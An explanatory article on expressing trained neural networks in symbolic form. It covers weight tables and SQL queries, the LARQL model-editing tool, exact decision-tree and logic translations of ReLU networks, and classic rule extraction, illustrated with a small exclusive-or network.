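# Storing Neural Network Weights in Symbolic Form, and What It Does for Interpretability

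## Weights, symbols and three meanings of the question

A neural network is a computer program that turns numbers into other numbers through a long series of multiplications and additions. Programmers choose the order of these steps, but most of the numbers used in them, called weights, are set during training, which automatically corrects them using many examples. The weights determine how the finished network behaves. A large model stores billions of them in plain arrays without labels, so a person who opens the file learns almost nothing about what the model does.

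Since the 1990s, researchers have tried to express the content of trained networks in symbolic form, as rules, graphs with named parts, formulas or programs. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* describes the most ambitious version of this aim, which is to read a network the way people read a computer program. Whether that is possible depends a good deal on what "storing a network symbolically" means. The phrase has at least three meanings, and a network with two inputs is enough to show how they differ.

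### Weights, activations and transformers

Jurafsky and Martin (2024), in *Speech and Language Processing*, build networks out of small computing units. A unit multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, sums the products, adds a learned number called the bias (which most people count among the weights), and applies a simple non-linear function to the result. A common choice is the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. The function's output is the unit's activation. The weights stay fixed after training, while the network computes new activations for every input. Units are arranged in layers, and each layer takes the previous layer's activations as its inputs. The weights between two layers form a matrix, with one row for each receiving unit and one column for each sending unit.

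The transformer is the network design behind today's language models. It splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a list of numbers, called the residual stream, for each token's position. Attention layers bring in information from other positions. MLP layers, made of ordinary units like those just described, work on each position separately. Both kinds of layer add their results to the residual stream, and a final matrix turns the stream into a score for every token that might come next.

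Single units in such a model seldom have a clear meaning, so researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of the insides of networks, work with other parts. The survey *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) gives the usual vocabulary. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, usually as a direction among its activations, meaning a particular combination of units. A circuit is a part of the network that carries out one identifiable computation. Superposition is the representation of more features than there are dimensions, so that features overlap. The transformer in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* has a residual stream 256 numbers wide, and the researchers describe its single MLP layer with 4,096 features, so the features must overlap. Superposition also produces interference weights, which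 are connections between features that exist only because the features overlap. The vocabulary is provisional, and *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) lists as an open question whether directions and superposition are the right frame.

### A network small enough to read

Exclusive-or is the function of two inputs, each 0 or 1, that gives 1 when exactly one of them is 1. Minsky and Papert proved in 1969 that a single unit cannot compute it. A unit of the simple kind they studied draws a straight line through the plane of possible inputs, and no straight line has (0,1) and (1,0) on one side and (0,0) and (1,1) on the other. Two layers are enough. Jurafsky and Martin work through a solution from an earlier textbook, and a slightly simplified version of it is:

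h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)
h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)
y = h1 − 2·h2

| x1 | x2 | h1 | h2 | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The hidden units h1 and h2 have the same values for (0,1) and (1,0). That merging is what makes the problem solvable for the output unit. A computer would store the network as nine numbers:

```
W1 = | 1  1 |    b1 = |  0 |    W2 = | 1  -2 |    b2 = 0
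     | 1  1 |         | -1 |
```

The same network can be written as the nested formula y = max(0, x1 + x2) − 2·max(0, x1 + x2 − 1). It can also be written as the rule that the output is 1 if exactly one input is on, and 0 otherwise.

### Re-encoding, equivalence and mechanism

The nested formula re-encodes the matrices without losing anything. Anyone can recover the nine numbers from it by reading a missing multiplier as 1 and a missing bias as 0. The formula therefore also preserves what the network does on inputs nobody had in mind, such as giving 1 for (0.5, 0.5) and −1 for (2, 1). The gain is in the layout, which makes it easier to see that both hidden units depend only on the sum of the inputs.

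The rule has a looser relation to the network, behavioural equivalence, which always holds relative to a stated set of inputs. The rule and the network agree on the four inputs in the table, but the rule is undefined for (0.5, 0.5). The textbook's version of the network also has a ReLU on the output. It agrees on the four inputs too, but gives 0 for (2, 1) instead of −1. A quite different network, y = ReLU(x1 − x2) + ReLU(x2 − x1), also computes exclusive-or on 0s and 1s, but it compares the inputs instead of adding them, and it gives 0 for (0.5, 0.5). The rule fits all three networks equally well because it describes only their outputs on the four inputs and omits the weights, the hidden units and the behaviour on all other inputs.

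Enlarging the set of inputs does not make it possible to recover the weights. Doubling the weights into h1 and halving the weight out of it leaves the network's output exactly the same for every pair of real numbers.

A translation can also keep the mechanism. Consider a short program that counts the inputs that are on, checks whether both are on, and if so subtracts 2 from the count. The count corresponds to h1 and the check to h2, which allows predictions that the rule does not. For example, if both inputs are on and h2 is held at 0, the program implies an output of 2, and the network does output 2. The program still discards the exact weights and the behaviour on fractions, but it preserves how the network divides the computation between h1 and h2.

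Even for this network, though, the counting program is not the only one that fits. h1 can also be read as "at least one input is on" and h2 as "both are on", so that the network computes "at least one, and not both". With h2 held at 0 and both inputs on, this logical reading predicts 1, but the network gives 2. That is a failure if only exact numbers count. If any output above 0.5 counts as a yes, however, both the logical reading and the counting program give the right answer for all six combinations of hidden values that the table allows. There is then no answer to which of the two the network "really" runs.

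Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, found the same problem on a larger scale. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each on exclusive-or and listed its possible explanations by brute force. In one search, they looked for circuits that still compute exclusive-or when the rest of the network is removed, and then for ways to label the circuits' units as logic gates. They found 85 perfect circuits, with an average of about 536 consistent labellings each. In the other search, they started from two candidate algorithms and looked for places in the activations where each might be implemented. They found 159 mappings that passed every intervention test, some for each algorithm. When they varied the width of the hidden layers from two units to five, the median number of labelled circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had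 exactly one.

These networks are tiny and their tasks are simple, which leaves them a lot of spare capacity. When Méloux and colleagues trained one network on several logic gates at once, the number of valid explanations fell, at least up to four gates. A large model with many tasks might therefore have fewer valid explanations, though nobody has shown this. In a bigger network trained to distinguish handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits, and in the small networks, preferring simpler explanations did not single one out. It seems safer to speak of *a* program that a network implements than of *the* program. The researchers mention the pragmatic option of accepting any explanation that supports prediction and control.

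### What makes a structure symbolic

*The Symbol Grounding Problem* (Harnad, 1990) assembles a definition of a symbol system from the classical work on computation. The system consists of arbitrary physical tokens, such as marks on paper or events in a computer, and explicit rules for manipulating them, which are themselves strings of tokens. The rules are based on the tokens' shapes, not their meanings. They combine and recombine tokens, which can be atomic or composite. It must be possible to assign meanings systematically to the whole system and all its parts.

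Harnad concludes that neural networks in general are not symbol systems, mainly because he requires a symbol system's rules to be explicit. There was already disagreement on this point when he wrote. He takes from Wittgenstein the difference between following a rule and merely behaving in accordance with one. A thermostat behaves as if it followed the rule "turn on the furnace below 70 degrees", but no part of it states that rule. Likewise, none of the exclusive-or network's nine numbers is a token for "exactly one".

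In 1976, Newell and Simon's *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry* added a requirement about use. In their account, a system can interpret an expression if the expression designates a process and the system can carry out that process. By this definition, an ordinary computer can interpret a program in a file but not an English sentence about a network, even if the sentence is true.

The digits in a weight file are discrete tokens, and the code that runs the network manipulates them by explicit rules of arithmetic. Together, the file and the code form a symbol system whose symbols stand for numbers. In that thin sense, every stored network is already symbolic, and the question has a trivial answer. But no part of the file stands for something in the task, as "count" does in the counting program. The useful sense of a symbolic form is therefore a structure of discrete, named parts, combined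 by explicit rules, in which the names refer to something beyond arithmetic.

### Five tests, and a formula that fails some of them

A structure can satisfy all of that and still not help a reader. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) distinguishes two tests that people tend to conflate. A model is simulatable if a person can work through every calculation from the input and parameters in reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. Even then, the meaning of a part can change with the model's other inputs. In Lipton's example, a linear model's weight for vaccination may link it to more flu or to less, depending on whether the model also has inputs for old age, infancy and weak immunity.

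Neither test measures whether a description is true of the network it came from. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) sets a stricter standard. The explanation must identify particular components or features, these must fit together into a circuit, and editing them must change the behaviour as predicted. This standard can be split into two tests, faithfulness and editability. A description is faithful if its parts correspond to what happens inside the network. It is editable if a person who wants a certain change in behaviour can find the part to alter and get that change without causing others. The remaining test, prediction, is whether the description gives the right answer on inputs that were not used to make it.

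These meanings are separate in practice. *Neural Network Symbolic expression* (Gorissen) offers a small MATLAB function that prints a network as one closed-form expression, so that people can use the network without the neural network toolbox. The example network has two inputs, three hidden units and one output, and it prints as a single long line containing thirteen weights and biases. One hidden unit appears in that line as 1.728941·x1 + 1.700224·x2 − 2.424871, inside an S-shaped function that has the same role as the ReLU.

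A person with a calculator can evaluate the expression in a few minutes. It is also faithful to the network, since it gives the same output for any input, up to rounding, and each hidden unit has its own piece of the text. But nothing in the expression explains why one of its numbers is 1.728941, and someone who wanted the network to behave differently would not know which number to change. In this case there is nothing to explain, because the example code creates the network and prints it without training it, so the numbers reflect no learning, but an expression from a well-trained network would look just the same.

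Calculating such a formula by hand also soon becomes unrealistic. If a network has three hidden layers of 100 units and the formula doesn't name intermediate results, the expression for each unit after the first layer contains the full expressions for all 100 units in the previous layer, and first-layer units appear a million times in total.

By contrast, the rule "exactly one input is on" is simple enough for a child to apply, and every word in it is meaningful, but it doesn't show where to intervene in the weights.

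However, rules have no general advantage here. Lipton denies that rule lists and decision trees (chains of yes-or-no questions) are inherently interpretable, since a long enough list can be harder to follow than a compact neural network. He also notes that an enormous tree may have only a short path to any one answer, so a person might be able to run it without understanding the whole. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), a comparison of interpretable models, limits the depth of its standard decision trees for this reason. In *Symbols and Neurons*, a 2026 review of symbolic explanations for neural networks, Stan, Sciavicco and Napoletano say comprehension depends on the choice of notation, on size, and on presentation, including the names. For example, if the two variables in the counting program were changed back to h1 and h2, it would run exactly as before, but the reader would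 have to work out from the arithmetic what they stand for.

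## The same weights stored as a graph, a table or a database

The exclusive-or network can be stored in two database tables as easily as in matrices. *SQL4NN* (Gerarts, Steegmans and Van den Bussche, 2025) keeps a network's units and their biases in one table, Node, and the connections and their weights in another, Edge. Input units have no bias, so they get a default value, 0 in this example.

| Node: id | bias |
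|---|---|
| x1 | 0 |
| x2 | 0 |
| h1 | 0 |
| h2 | −1 |
| y | 0 |

| Edge: src | dst | weight |
|---|---|---|
| x1 | h1 | 1 |
| x2 | h1 | 1 |
| x1 | h2 | 1 |
| x2 | h2 | 1 |
| h1 | y | 1 |
| h2 | y | −2 |

Together the tables describe a graph. The Node table has a row for each point, and the Edge table has a row for each arrow. The biases of h1, h2 and y and the six weights are the original nine numbers, so the re-encoding loses nothing. Neither the tables nor the matrices record that the hidden units apply a ReLU and the output unit doesn't, so a user still has to know that separately.

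Any network can be stored this way. The programmer alxmrs, in *I implemented a neural network in SQL*, relies on the fact that an array with any number of dimensions becomes a table once its indices serve as the key. A transformer's matrices then need columns for the matrix's name, the row, the column and the value. The drawback is that the tables get very large. Gerarts and colleagues timed networks with 10,000 units in each hidden layer, and the connections between two such layers take up 100 million rows in the Edge table.

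In return, people can question the weights in SQL, the standard language for databases, without writing a new program each time. The following query runs the exclusive-or network on a third table, Input, which holds a value for x1 and one for x2:

```sql
WITH Hidden AS (
  SELECT n.id, GREATEST(0, n.bias + SUM(e.weight * i.val)) AS val
  FROM Input i
  JOIN Edge e ON e.src = i.id
  JOIN Node n ON n.id = e.dst
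  GROUP BY n.id, n.bias
)
SELECT n.id, n.bias + SUM(e.weight * h.val) AS val
FROM Hidden h
JOIN Edge e ON e.src = h.id
JOIN Node n ON n.id = e.dst
GROUP BY n.id, n.bias;
```

If both inputs are 1, the first half gives h1 = 2 and h2 = 1, and the second half returns 0 for y. Deleting the row that connects h2 to y makes the same query return 2, as the network does when h2 is held at 0.

Grohe's *Query Languages for Machine-Learning Models* turns such deletions into a general query. An edge is useless for a given input if removing it leaves the output unchanged. For (1,1), the exclusive-or network has no useless edges. For (0,1), four of the six are useless, and the remaining two form the path from x2 through h1 to y. For (0,0), all six are useless because the output is 0 whichever edge is removed, so the query is little help for that input.

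Gerarts and colleagues ran their queries on small networks that read handwritten digits. One query finds units whose incoming weights are all close to zero, which are candidates for removal. A recursive query can work through the layers one at a time when the number of layers isn't known in advance. Another query measures how much each of an image's 784 pixels matters to the answer, but it was too slow for a live demonstration on a laptop.

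### Questions about the function and questions about the graph

Some questions concern inputs that nobody has tried. Gerarts and colleagues give the example of whether a speed controller could ever output more than 70 miles per hour. Running the network on more and more inputs can't settle that.

Grohe, Standke and colleagues (2025), in *Query Languages for Neural Networks*, compare two languages for asking such things. The black-box language is first-order logic over the real numbers. Its formulas contain arithmetic, comparisons, "for all" and "there exists", and a symbol F for the function that the network computes. For example, this formula states that small changes to an input a have only small effects:

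∀x ( d(x, a) < ε ⇒ |F(x) − F(a)| < δ )

Here d measures distance, and the user chooses the limits ε and δ. The language can also express counterfactual explanations, such as the smallest change to a loan application that would turn a refusal into an approval.

In the white-box language, which Grohe and colleagues call FO(SUM) and treat as an abstract version of SQL, the variables stand for units of the network instead of real numbers. Formulas can look up weights and biases, calculate with them and add up the results. If a network has one input unit, one hidden layer and one output unit, its output for the input value val is

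b(out) + Σ w(x, out) · ReLU( w(in, x) · val + b(x) )

where the sum runs over all hidden units x, w gives the weight of an edge and b the bias of a unit.

The white-box language can express the condition that the first hidden layer has more than a million units, but the black-box language can't, because F contains no information about the units. The black-box language also can't distinguish the exclusive-or network from the version with doubled weights into h1 and a halved weight out of it. However, it can easily express "for every possible input", whereas the variables in a white-box formula range over only finitely many units.

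To compare the languages fairly, Grohe and colleagues look at model-agnostic queries, which have the same answer for any two networks that compute the same function. If the number of layers is unknown, the white-box language can express only those model-agnostic queries whose answer is always yes or always no. This is because its formulas can inspect only a limited neighbourhood of each unit, and stretching an edge into a long chain of edges with weight 1 doesn't change the function.

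Once the depth is fixed, however, the white-box language can express every black-box query that uses only linear arithmetic, which covers many of the properties that people want to verify. This is the main theorem, which the researchers paraphrase as "SQL can verify neural networks." The proof is difficult, but the exclusive-or network shows the idea. Its hidden units switch on at x1 + x2 = 0 and x1 + x2 = 1, and these two lines cut the plane of inputs into three strips. The output is 0 in one strip, x1 + x2 in the next and 2 − (x1 + x2) in the last. The output never exceeds 1, and a query can verify this by checking the three formulas on their strips instead of infinitely many points. Every ReLU network divides its input space into finitely many such pieces, and the weights determine where they are.

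For networks of a fixed depth, the white-box language can compute the integral of the network's function, which the black-box language provably can't. Gerarts and colleagues computed such an integral in SQL for a network trained to imitate a sine wave, whose integral over a full period should be 0.

These queries are also efficient in theory. For a fixed query, the answering time grows no faster than a polynomial in the network's size. Grohe gives a tighter bound by placing the queries in uniform TC0, a class of problems that circuits of constant depth and polynomial size can solve.

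In *Recursive querying of neural networks via weighted structures*, Grohe, Standke and colleagues (2026) remove the fixed-depth restriction by adding recursion. A recursive formula computes each unit's value once the units before it have theirs, so a single query can run a network of any depth. Without limits, however, recursion can produce extremely large values. A formula that keeps squaring its own result produces 2^(2^d) on a chain of d edges, a number that takes about 2^d binary digits to write. Grohe and colleagues therefore forbid multiplying two values that both come from the recursion, which keeps the running time polynomial.

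Even so, they prove that some very simple questions are hard. Deciding whether a network with just one input and one output ever outputs anything other than 0 is already NP-complete, meaning as hard as any problem whose solutions are easy to check. Unless P = NP, the restricted language cannot express this question for networks of every depth. Changing how the weights are stored can't remove this difficulty, because it comes from the question itself.

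Shallow networks present a practical obstacle too. *MLSkip* (Stoian, Gerarts and colleagues, 2026) turned the idea behind the theorem into software that computes the pieces of a network's function in advance and stores them in tables. The tests used networks with two inputs and one hidden layer of 32 units, or about 130 weights. The largest table had 32,000 rows and took only 0.8 seconds to prepare, but the computation required grows doubly exponentially with the number of inputs, and the software can't yet handle a second hidden layer. An existing verification tool, Marabou, was about twice as fast as *MLSkip* on the same kind of network.

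Other database researchers have decided that the weights aren't worth storing. In *Inspecting Neural Networks with Queries*, Paul, Quadir and colleagues record only a network's biases, its predictions, and whether each unit was active for each example during training. They omit the weights because these are by far the largest part of the network, change little from one step to the next, and are "hard to interpret in isolation." Recording the rest added 16–22% to the training time. On a dataset about people's incomes, one query showed that more than 91% of the 224 hidden units kept switching between active and inactive, which the researchers read as a sign of unstable training. They haven't yet tested whether acting on such signals improves anything.

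### LARQL and the model as a database

None of these tables contains names for things outside the network, but LARQL supplies them. Chris Hay, an engineer at IBM, released this open-source tool in spring 2026. Its README opens with the slogan "The model IS the database." LARQL turns a transformer's weights into a folder called a vindex (short for vector index) and offers a query language that resembles SQL.

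The idea behind it is older. In 2021, Geva and colleagues published the finding that MLP layers behave like key-value memories, and Axorum, a long article about Hay's work, lists it among the foundations of LARQL, together with later methods for editing single facts in the weights. If x is the residual stream at some position, a standard MLP layer adds this to it (leaving out biases):

Σ f(kᵢ · x) · vᵢ

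The sum runs over the layer's units. The key kᵢ determines how strongly unit i responds to the stream, and the value vᵢ is what the unit writes back. Gemma 3 4B, the Google model in LARQL's main example, has a variant with three vectors per unit, called gate, up and down:

Σ f(gᵢ · x) · (uᵢ · x) · dᵢ

LARQL treats the gate vector as a condition and the down vector as an effect. When a user enters DESCRIBE "France", LARQL takes the model's vector for that word and finds the gate vectors that best match it. For each matching unit, it looks up which words the down vector makes more likely. The results appear as labelled edges: capital → Paris in layer 27, language → French in layer 24, continent → Europe in layer 25 and borders → Spain in layer 18.

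The example lists 34 layers, 348.2K features and 512 relation types. This is about 10,240 features per layer, so a "feature" appears to be one MLP unit. Because of superposition, one unit need not correspond to one fact. The relation types are stored in one file as clusters of similar relations, and a separate file holds the labels that the README calls "probe-confirmed". All four labels for France are marked "(probe)". In interpretability, a probe is usually a test for whether some information is present in a network's activations, but the README doesn't explain what these probes were or how often they failed.

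An edge may not be a fact the model looks up. DESCRIBE doesn't run the model, so it compares gate vectors with the word's initial vector instead of the residual stream that would reach layer 27. It also ignores the up vector. In the formula above, uᵢ · x can be negative, and the unit may then make "Paris" less likely.

LARQL's own trace of the prompt "The capital of France is" also suggests that the table of edges alone doesn't reveal how the model arrives at its answer. The trace shows which word the model would choose if it stopped after a given layer. "Paris" ranks tenth after layer 23 and first after layer 24, with a probability of 71%, which rises to 99.7% after layer 25. At layer 24, attention added 105.7 to the score for "Paris" and the MLP layer added 24.4, though the MLP layers contribute a great deal in layers 23 and 25. The capital → Paris edge is in layer 27, so it can at most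 reinforce an answer the model has already reached.

The README also warns that DESCRIBE gives noisy results for GPT-OSS, a model with 4-bit weights, and recommends running the model instead. In that case, running the model reveals information that querying it as a "database" can't.

LARQL can also write facts into the model. For example, when a user enters INSERT with the triple (John Coyle, lives-in, Colchester), LARQL assigns it to unit 8,821 in layer 26. It records the change in a removable patch and leaves the original files unchanged. COMPILE then writes the edited vindex's changed down vectors into a copy of the weights. The result can be an ordinary model file, which other software can load without LARQL support.

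The README's full demonstration inserts Poseidon as the capital of Atlantis, compiles the result and opens it in a new session. The model then gives "Pose", the beginning of "Poseidon", a probability of 57% after "The capital of Atlantis is". It still answers "Paris" for "The capital of France is", and the README counts this neighbouring fact as preserved. But the probability of "Paris" is 67%, compared with 98% for the same prompt in the README's opening example. If the two runs are comparable, adding one invented city noticeably weakened the model's answer about France, whereas adding a row to a real database leaves the other rows unchanged. A search for the closest gate vectors also always finds something, even where a real database would return nothing.

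Independent evidence is scarce. Axorum, which is enthusiastic about the project, points out that interpretability specialists had not visibly engaged with it, and that the editing experiments used a 4-billion-parameter model and tested only direct recall. Nobody had shown that the model could use an inserted fact as one step in a longer argument. Divinci AI, a company that publishes vindexes of many other models, reports that one kind of edit fails in models with 1-bit weights because other parts of the MLP layers compensate for it. But the company sells licences for its vindexes, and its papers were still unpublished.

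So LARQL can index a transformer's units and write at least some facts into a small model, which then repeats them when asked. The slogan goes well beyond this, and some of the coverage goes further still. daax-dev's *LLMs Are Databases* (2026), a summary of one of Hay's videos, claims that language models are "physically graph databases". Every network is a graph of units connected by weights, as the exclusive-or tables show, but that alone does not make it a graph of facts such as countries and their capitals.

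### Do the labels mean anything?

Drew McDermott described this gap in *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity* (1976), where he criticized a habit he called wishful mnemonics. In a passage quoted in *wishful mnemonics* (2023), he complains about programmers who name the main loop of a program UNDERSTAND, and advises them to call it G0034 and see whether they can still convince anyone that it understands something. *Truly Part of You*, on Read the Sequences, gives another of his examples, a program that represents happiness by linking a node called HAPPINESS to a node called STATE-OF-MIND. Renaming the second node G1073 wouldn't change how the program works, but it would make the program look much less like a theory of happiness.

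The renaming does not change what the program can do because the program, like any symbol system in Harnad's sense, works only with the shapes of its tokens. The names are therefore no evidence that the program represents what they suggest.

With codes in place of the relation labels, LARQL's answer about France might look like this:

```
France
  R017 → Paris     layer 27
  R203 → French    layer 24
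  R088 → Europe    layer 25
  R311 → Spain     layer 18
```

Changing the labels would not change the model's answers, because the labels are stored separately from the weights. The names "France" and "Paris" are justified because the tokenizer links them to text in the model's input and output, but nothing comparable links R017 to capitals. Paris is also the largest city in France, so the edge could equally mean "largest city".

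A reader could still learn something about what a code means from the pattern of its edges. If R017 also linked Japan to Tokyo and Australia to Canberra, the reader could work out that it meant "capital". If it linked Australia to Sydney instead, "largest city" would be a better guess. The label would just be a convenient abbreviation for the pattern.

Experiments on the network can provide stronger evidence. In the exclusive-or network, suppose someone labels h2 "both inputs are on". If the label is right, deleting the edge from h2 to y should change the output for (1,1) and for no other row of the truth table, and it does. The deletion would have the same effect if the unit were called G0034, so this evidence doesn't depend on how the label sounds. It doesn't rule out other labels, though, because "the count minus one, if that is positive" passes the same test.

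A similar test for LARQL would switch off all units labelled "capital" and ask about many countries. If the label is right, the model should do worse on capitals but not on languages or continents. If it also did worse on largest cities, the label would be too narrow. LARQL already includes tools for switching off parts of a model, but the README reports no such test of its labels. The demonstration tested the inserted fact only in the easiest way, by asking for the capital of Atlantis, so the model might also name Poseidon as the country's language or king.

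## Exact translation into rules, decision trees and logic

Storing weights in tables doesn't change the network, whereas converting it to a decision tree replaces it with a series of tests on the input. Each branch of the tree ends in a leaf, which gives the result. Every feedforward network (one without loops) made of ReLU units has an equivalent decision tree that gives the same output for every possible input.

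This works because every ReLU is either on, and passes its weighted sum along, or off, and outputs 0. With the on and off units fixed, the network only multiplies by fixed numbers and adds, so its output is a linear formula in the inputs. The list of on and off units is the input's activation pattern, and all inputs with the same pattern share the same formula. The network therefore computes a piecewise linear function.

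For the exclusive-or network, the linear pieces are the three strips from the SQL example. With s = x1 + x2, its hidden units are h1 = ReLU(s) and h2 = ReLU(s − 1), and they allow four patterns on paper:

| h1 | h2 | Condition | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | s ≤ 0 | 0 |
| on | off | 0 < s ≤ 1 | s |
| on | on | s > 1 | s − 2(s − 1) = 2 − s |
| off | on | s ≤ 0 and s > 1 | impossible |

The three possible patterns are the leaves of this tree:

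```
Is s > 0?
  no:  y = 0
  yes: Is s > 1?
         no:  y = s
         yes: y = 2 - s
```

Unlike the rule "exactly one input is on", the tree also matches the network on fractions and all other numbers.

Units in later layers need more care, because their tests differ from branch to branch. The textbook's version of the network has a ReLU on the output, which adds the question whether y is positive. Where both hidden units are on, this means 2 − s > 0, or s < 2, so the branch splits in two. On the other branches the answer is already settled. Monke, Fresz and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees*, give the general recipe, with one level of the tree for each unit. Suppose a network has two hidden layers and weight matrices W1, W2 and W3. Let A1 and A2 be diagonal matrices with a 1 for every unit that is on and a 0 for every unit that is off.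 Leaving out biases, the formula at a leaf is

y = W3 · A2 · W2 · A1 · W1 · x

and the shorter product W2 · A1 · W1 · x gives the sums that the second layer's tests compare with 0.

*Unwrapping All ReLU Networks* (2023) proves the equivalence for all feedforward ReLU networks and all real inputs, and credits Aytekin with observing it a year earlier. The proof doesn't cover transformers, because their attention layers multiply activations with each other, so the function is not piecewise linear. Researchers who want a symbolic form of a transformer mostly try to recover a program instead.

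### The number of leaves

A network with n ReLUs has up to 2ⁿ activation patterns. That is about a million for 20 units and about 10³⁰ for 100.

When there are few inputs, geometry keeps the number much lower. With two inputs, each unit in the first layer switches on along a straight line, and n lines cannot cut a plane into 2ⁿ pieces. In general, a layer of n units with d inputs produces at most

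C(n,0) + C(n,1) + … + C(n,d)

pieces, where C(n,i) is the number of ways to choose i things out of n. The networks in the MLSkip tests had two inputs and 32 hidden units, so they had at most 1 + 32 + 496 = 529 pieces, compared with 4.3 billion patterns on paper. A second layer of 32 units could cut each of those pieces into at most 529 smaller ones, about 280,000 in all. For a fixed number of inputs and layers, the bound grows only polynomially with the width. But the saving disappears when a layer has no more units than the network has inputs. If a network that reads 784 pixels starts with a layer of 100 units, all 2¹⁰⁰ patterns can occur.

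The number of linear regions also depends on the definition. Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, found six non-equivalent definitions in earlier papers. For example, the textbook's exclusive-or network outputs 0 both for s ≤ 0 and for s ≥ 2, so it has four regions if each region must be connected, but three if all inputs with the same formula count as one region. Stargalla and colleagues also describe a network with six ReLUs that has seven activation patterns but computes a function with only three linear pieces. A tree with a leaf for every pattern can therefore be larger than the function requires.

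It is hard to find out how much larger. Stargalla and colleagues prove that counting the regions exactly is #P-hard under all six definitions, even with one hidden layer. (An NP problem is to decide whether a solution exists, and the corresponding #P problem is to count the solutions.) With two or more hidden layers, even deciding whether a network has more than one region is NP-hard.

RENTT, the software by Monke and colleagues, avoids the explosion by building only the branches that at least one training example reaches. On three small datasets, its running time grew roughly as the number of hidden units to the power of 1.3 to 1.5, while an older program's grew as the 19th power. Extrapolating these trends to 10,000 hidden units gives between 3 and 30 minutes for RENTT and about 6 × 10⁴⁹ years for the older program, though RENTT would also need 31 to 630 gigabytes of memory. An input with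 a new pattern has no leaf until someone adds one, so the stored tree is exact for the training data but not for every input. The tree has at most one leaf per training example, and for a large network with many patterns it might come close to that limit.

### Formulas with degrees of truth

A tree spreads the network out into separate cases. A logical formula can keep it in one piece, provided that the logic allows truth values between 0 and 1. Łukasiewicz logic does, and its main operations are very close to ReLUs:

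- not x: ¬x = 1 − x
- x or y: x ⊕ y = min(1, x + y)
- x and y: x ⊙ y = max(0, x + y − 1)

For inputs between 0 and 1, the hidden unit h2 is exactly x1 ⊙ x2, and the whole exclusive-or network equals

(x1 ⊕ x2) ⊙ ¬(x1 ⊙ x2)

which reads "one or the other, and not both". The formula gives the right output for fractions too. Like the earlier logical reading of the network, though, it preserves only behaviour, since it predicts the wrong number if both inputs are on and someone holds h2 at 0.

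*Complete Identification of Deep ReLU Networks through Łukasiewicz Logic* (2026) turns this kind of correspondence into a method. It reads a formula off a deep network unit by unit, rewrites the formula with the axioms of the logic, and converts the result back into a network. One of its examples yields the formula

(x ⊙ y) ⊕ ((¬x ⊙ y) ⊙ (x ⊙ ¬y))

The part after ⊕ is always 0. Its first half is positive only if y is greater than x, and its second half only if x is greater than y, so at least one half is 0 and the other is at most 1. Applying the axioms removes this part and leaves a network with a single unit that computes x ⊙ y. The method works for arbitrary real weights, apart from degenerate cases, as long as the inputs stay within fixed limits.

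### Extracting rules

People were extracting rules from networks long before these theorems were proved, but the rules were usually approximate. *From MLPs to Logic* (Alsowail, Ho and Mackie, 2026) gives the usual classification of these methods. Decompositional methods examine the weights and activations. Pedagogical methods treat the network as a black box, collect its outputs for many inputs, and fit a simpler model to them. Eclectic methods combine the two.

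*Template-Based Algorithms for Connectionist Rule Extraction*, by Alexander and Mozer, presents a decompositional method from the mid-1990s for turning weights into rules. It describes each unit by an n-of-m expression, which is true if at least n of m conditions are true. The expression is an "or" when n = 1 and an "and" when n = m. The units have S-shaped activation functions, and their inputs are −1 for false and +1 for true.

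Every such expression has a template, an idealized set of weights that computes it. Each of the m relevant weights is p, or −p if its input must be false. The other weights are 0, and the bias is (1 + m − 2n)·p. If j of the m conditions are met, the weighted sum plus the bias is p·(2j − m) + p·(1 + m − 2n) = p·(2(j − n) + 1), which is positive exactly when j is at least n.

A unit with 20 inputs has more than 46 billion possible n-of-m expressions. But for given n and m, the best template always uses the m weights with the largest absolute values. The sign of the bias rules out about half of the remaining combinations, which leaves 110 candidates. For each candidate, a formula gives the p that brings the template closest to the real weights, and the algorithm then chooses the closest of these templates.

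For example, suppose a unit has the weights 3.9, 4.2 and −0.2 for the inputs A, B and C, and a bias of −3.6. The closest template is (3.9, 3.9, 0) with a bias of −3.9, which means "A and B". The extraction error is the squared distance between the template and the weights, divided by the squared length of the weight vector. Here it is about 0.5%.

Alexander and Mozer tested the method on a benchmark puzzle in which the answer is yes if exactly two of six attributes have their first value. The rules for the two hidden units were "at least two" and "at least three", and the output rule was "the first unit but not the second". Together, these rules have the same structure as "at least one, and not both" in the exclusive-or network. They were right on all 432 test cases.

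On real data, the rules were sometimes less accurate than the network. They got 95.2% of breast cancer cases right, compared with 95.8% for the network. For recognizing promoters, the stretches of DNA where the copying of a gene begins, a single 5-of-m rule reached 87.6% and the network 94.2%. An older method by Towell and Shavlik had reached 93–96% on promoters, but one of its rules was an inequality with seven weighted counts of DNA patterns. The templates assume that hidden units are nearly always close to −1 or +1. A small p suggests that they aren't, in which case the rule gives a yes-or-no output where the unit's output is graded.

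Alsowail and colleagues used a pedagogical method. They trained a network on 569 breast cancer cases, fitted a decision tree to its predictions, and wrote the tree's paths as 14 rules. The step from tree to rules is exact, but the tree only approximates the network. The network was 94% accurate and the rules were 89% accurate. Deleting three rules raised the accuracy of the rule set to 92%, which is good for diagnosis but is little evidence that the rules match the network better. Accuracy is a poor measure of fidelity, which is how often the rules agree with the network. A network that is 94% accurate and rules that are 89% accurate could agree on as many as 95% of cases or as few as 83%, depending on how many mistakes they share.

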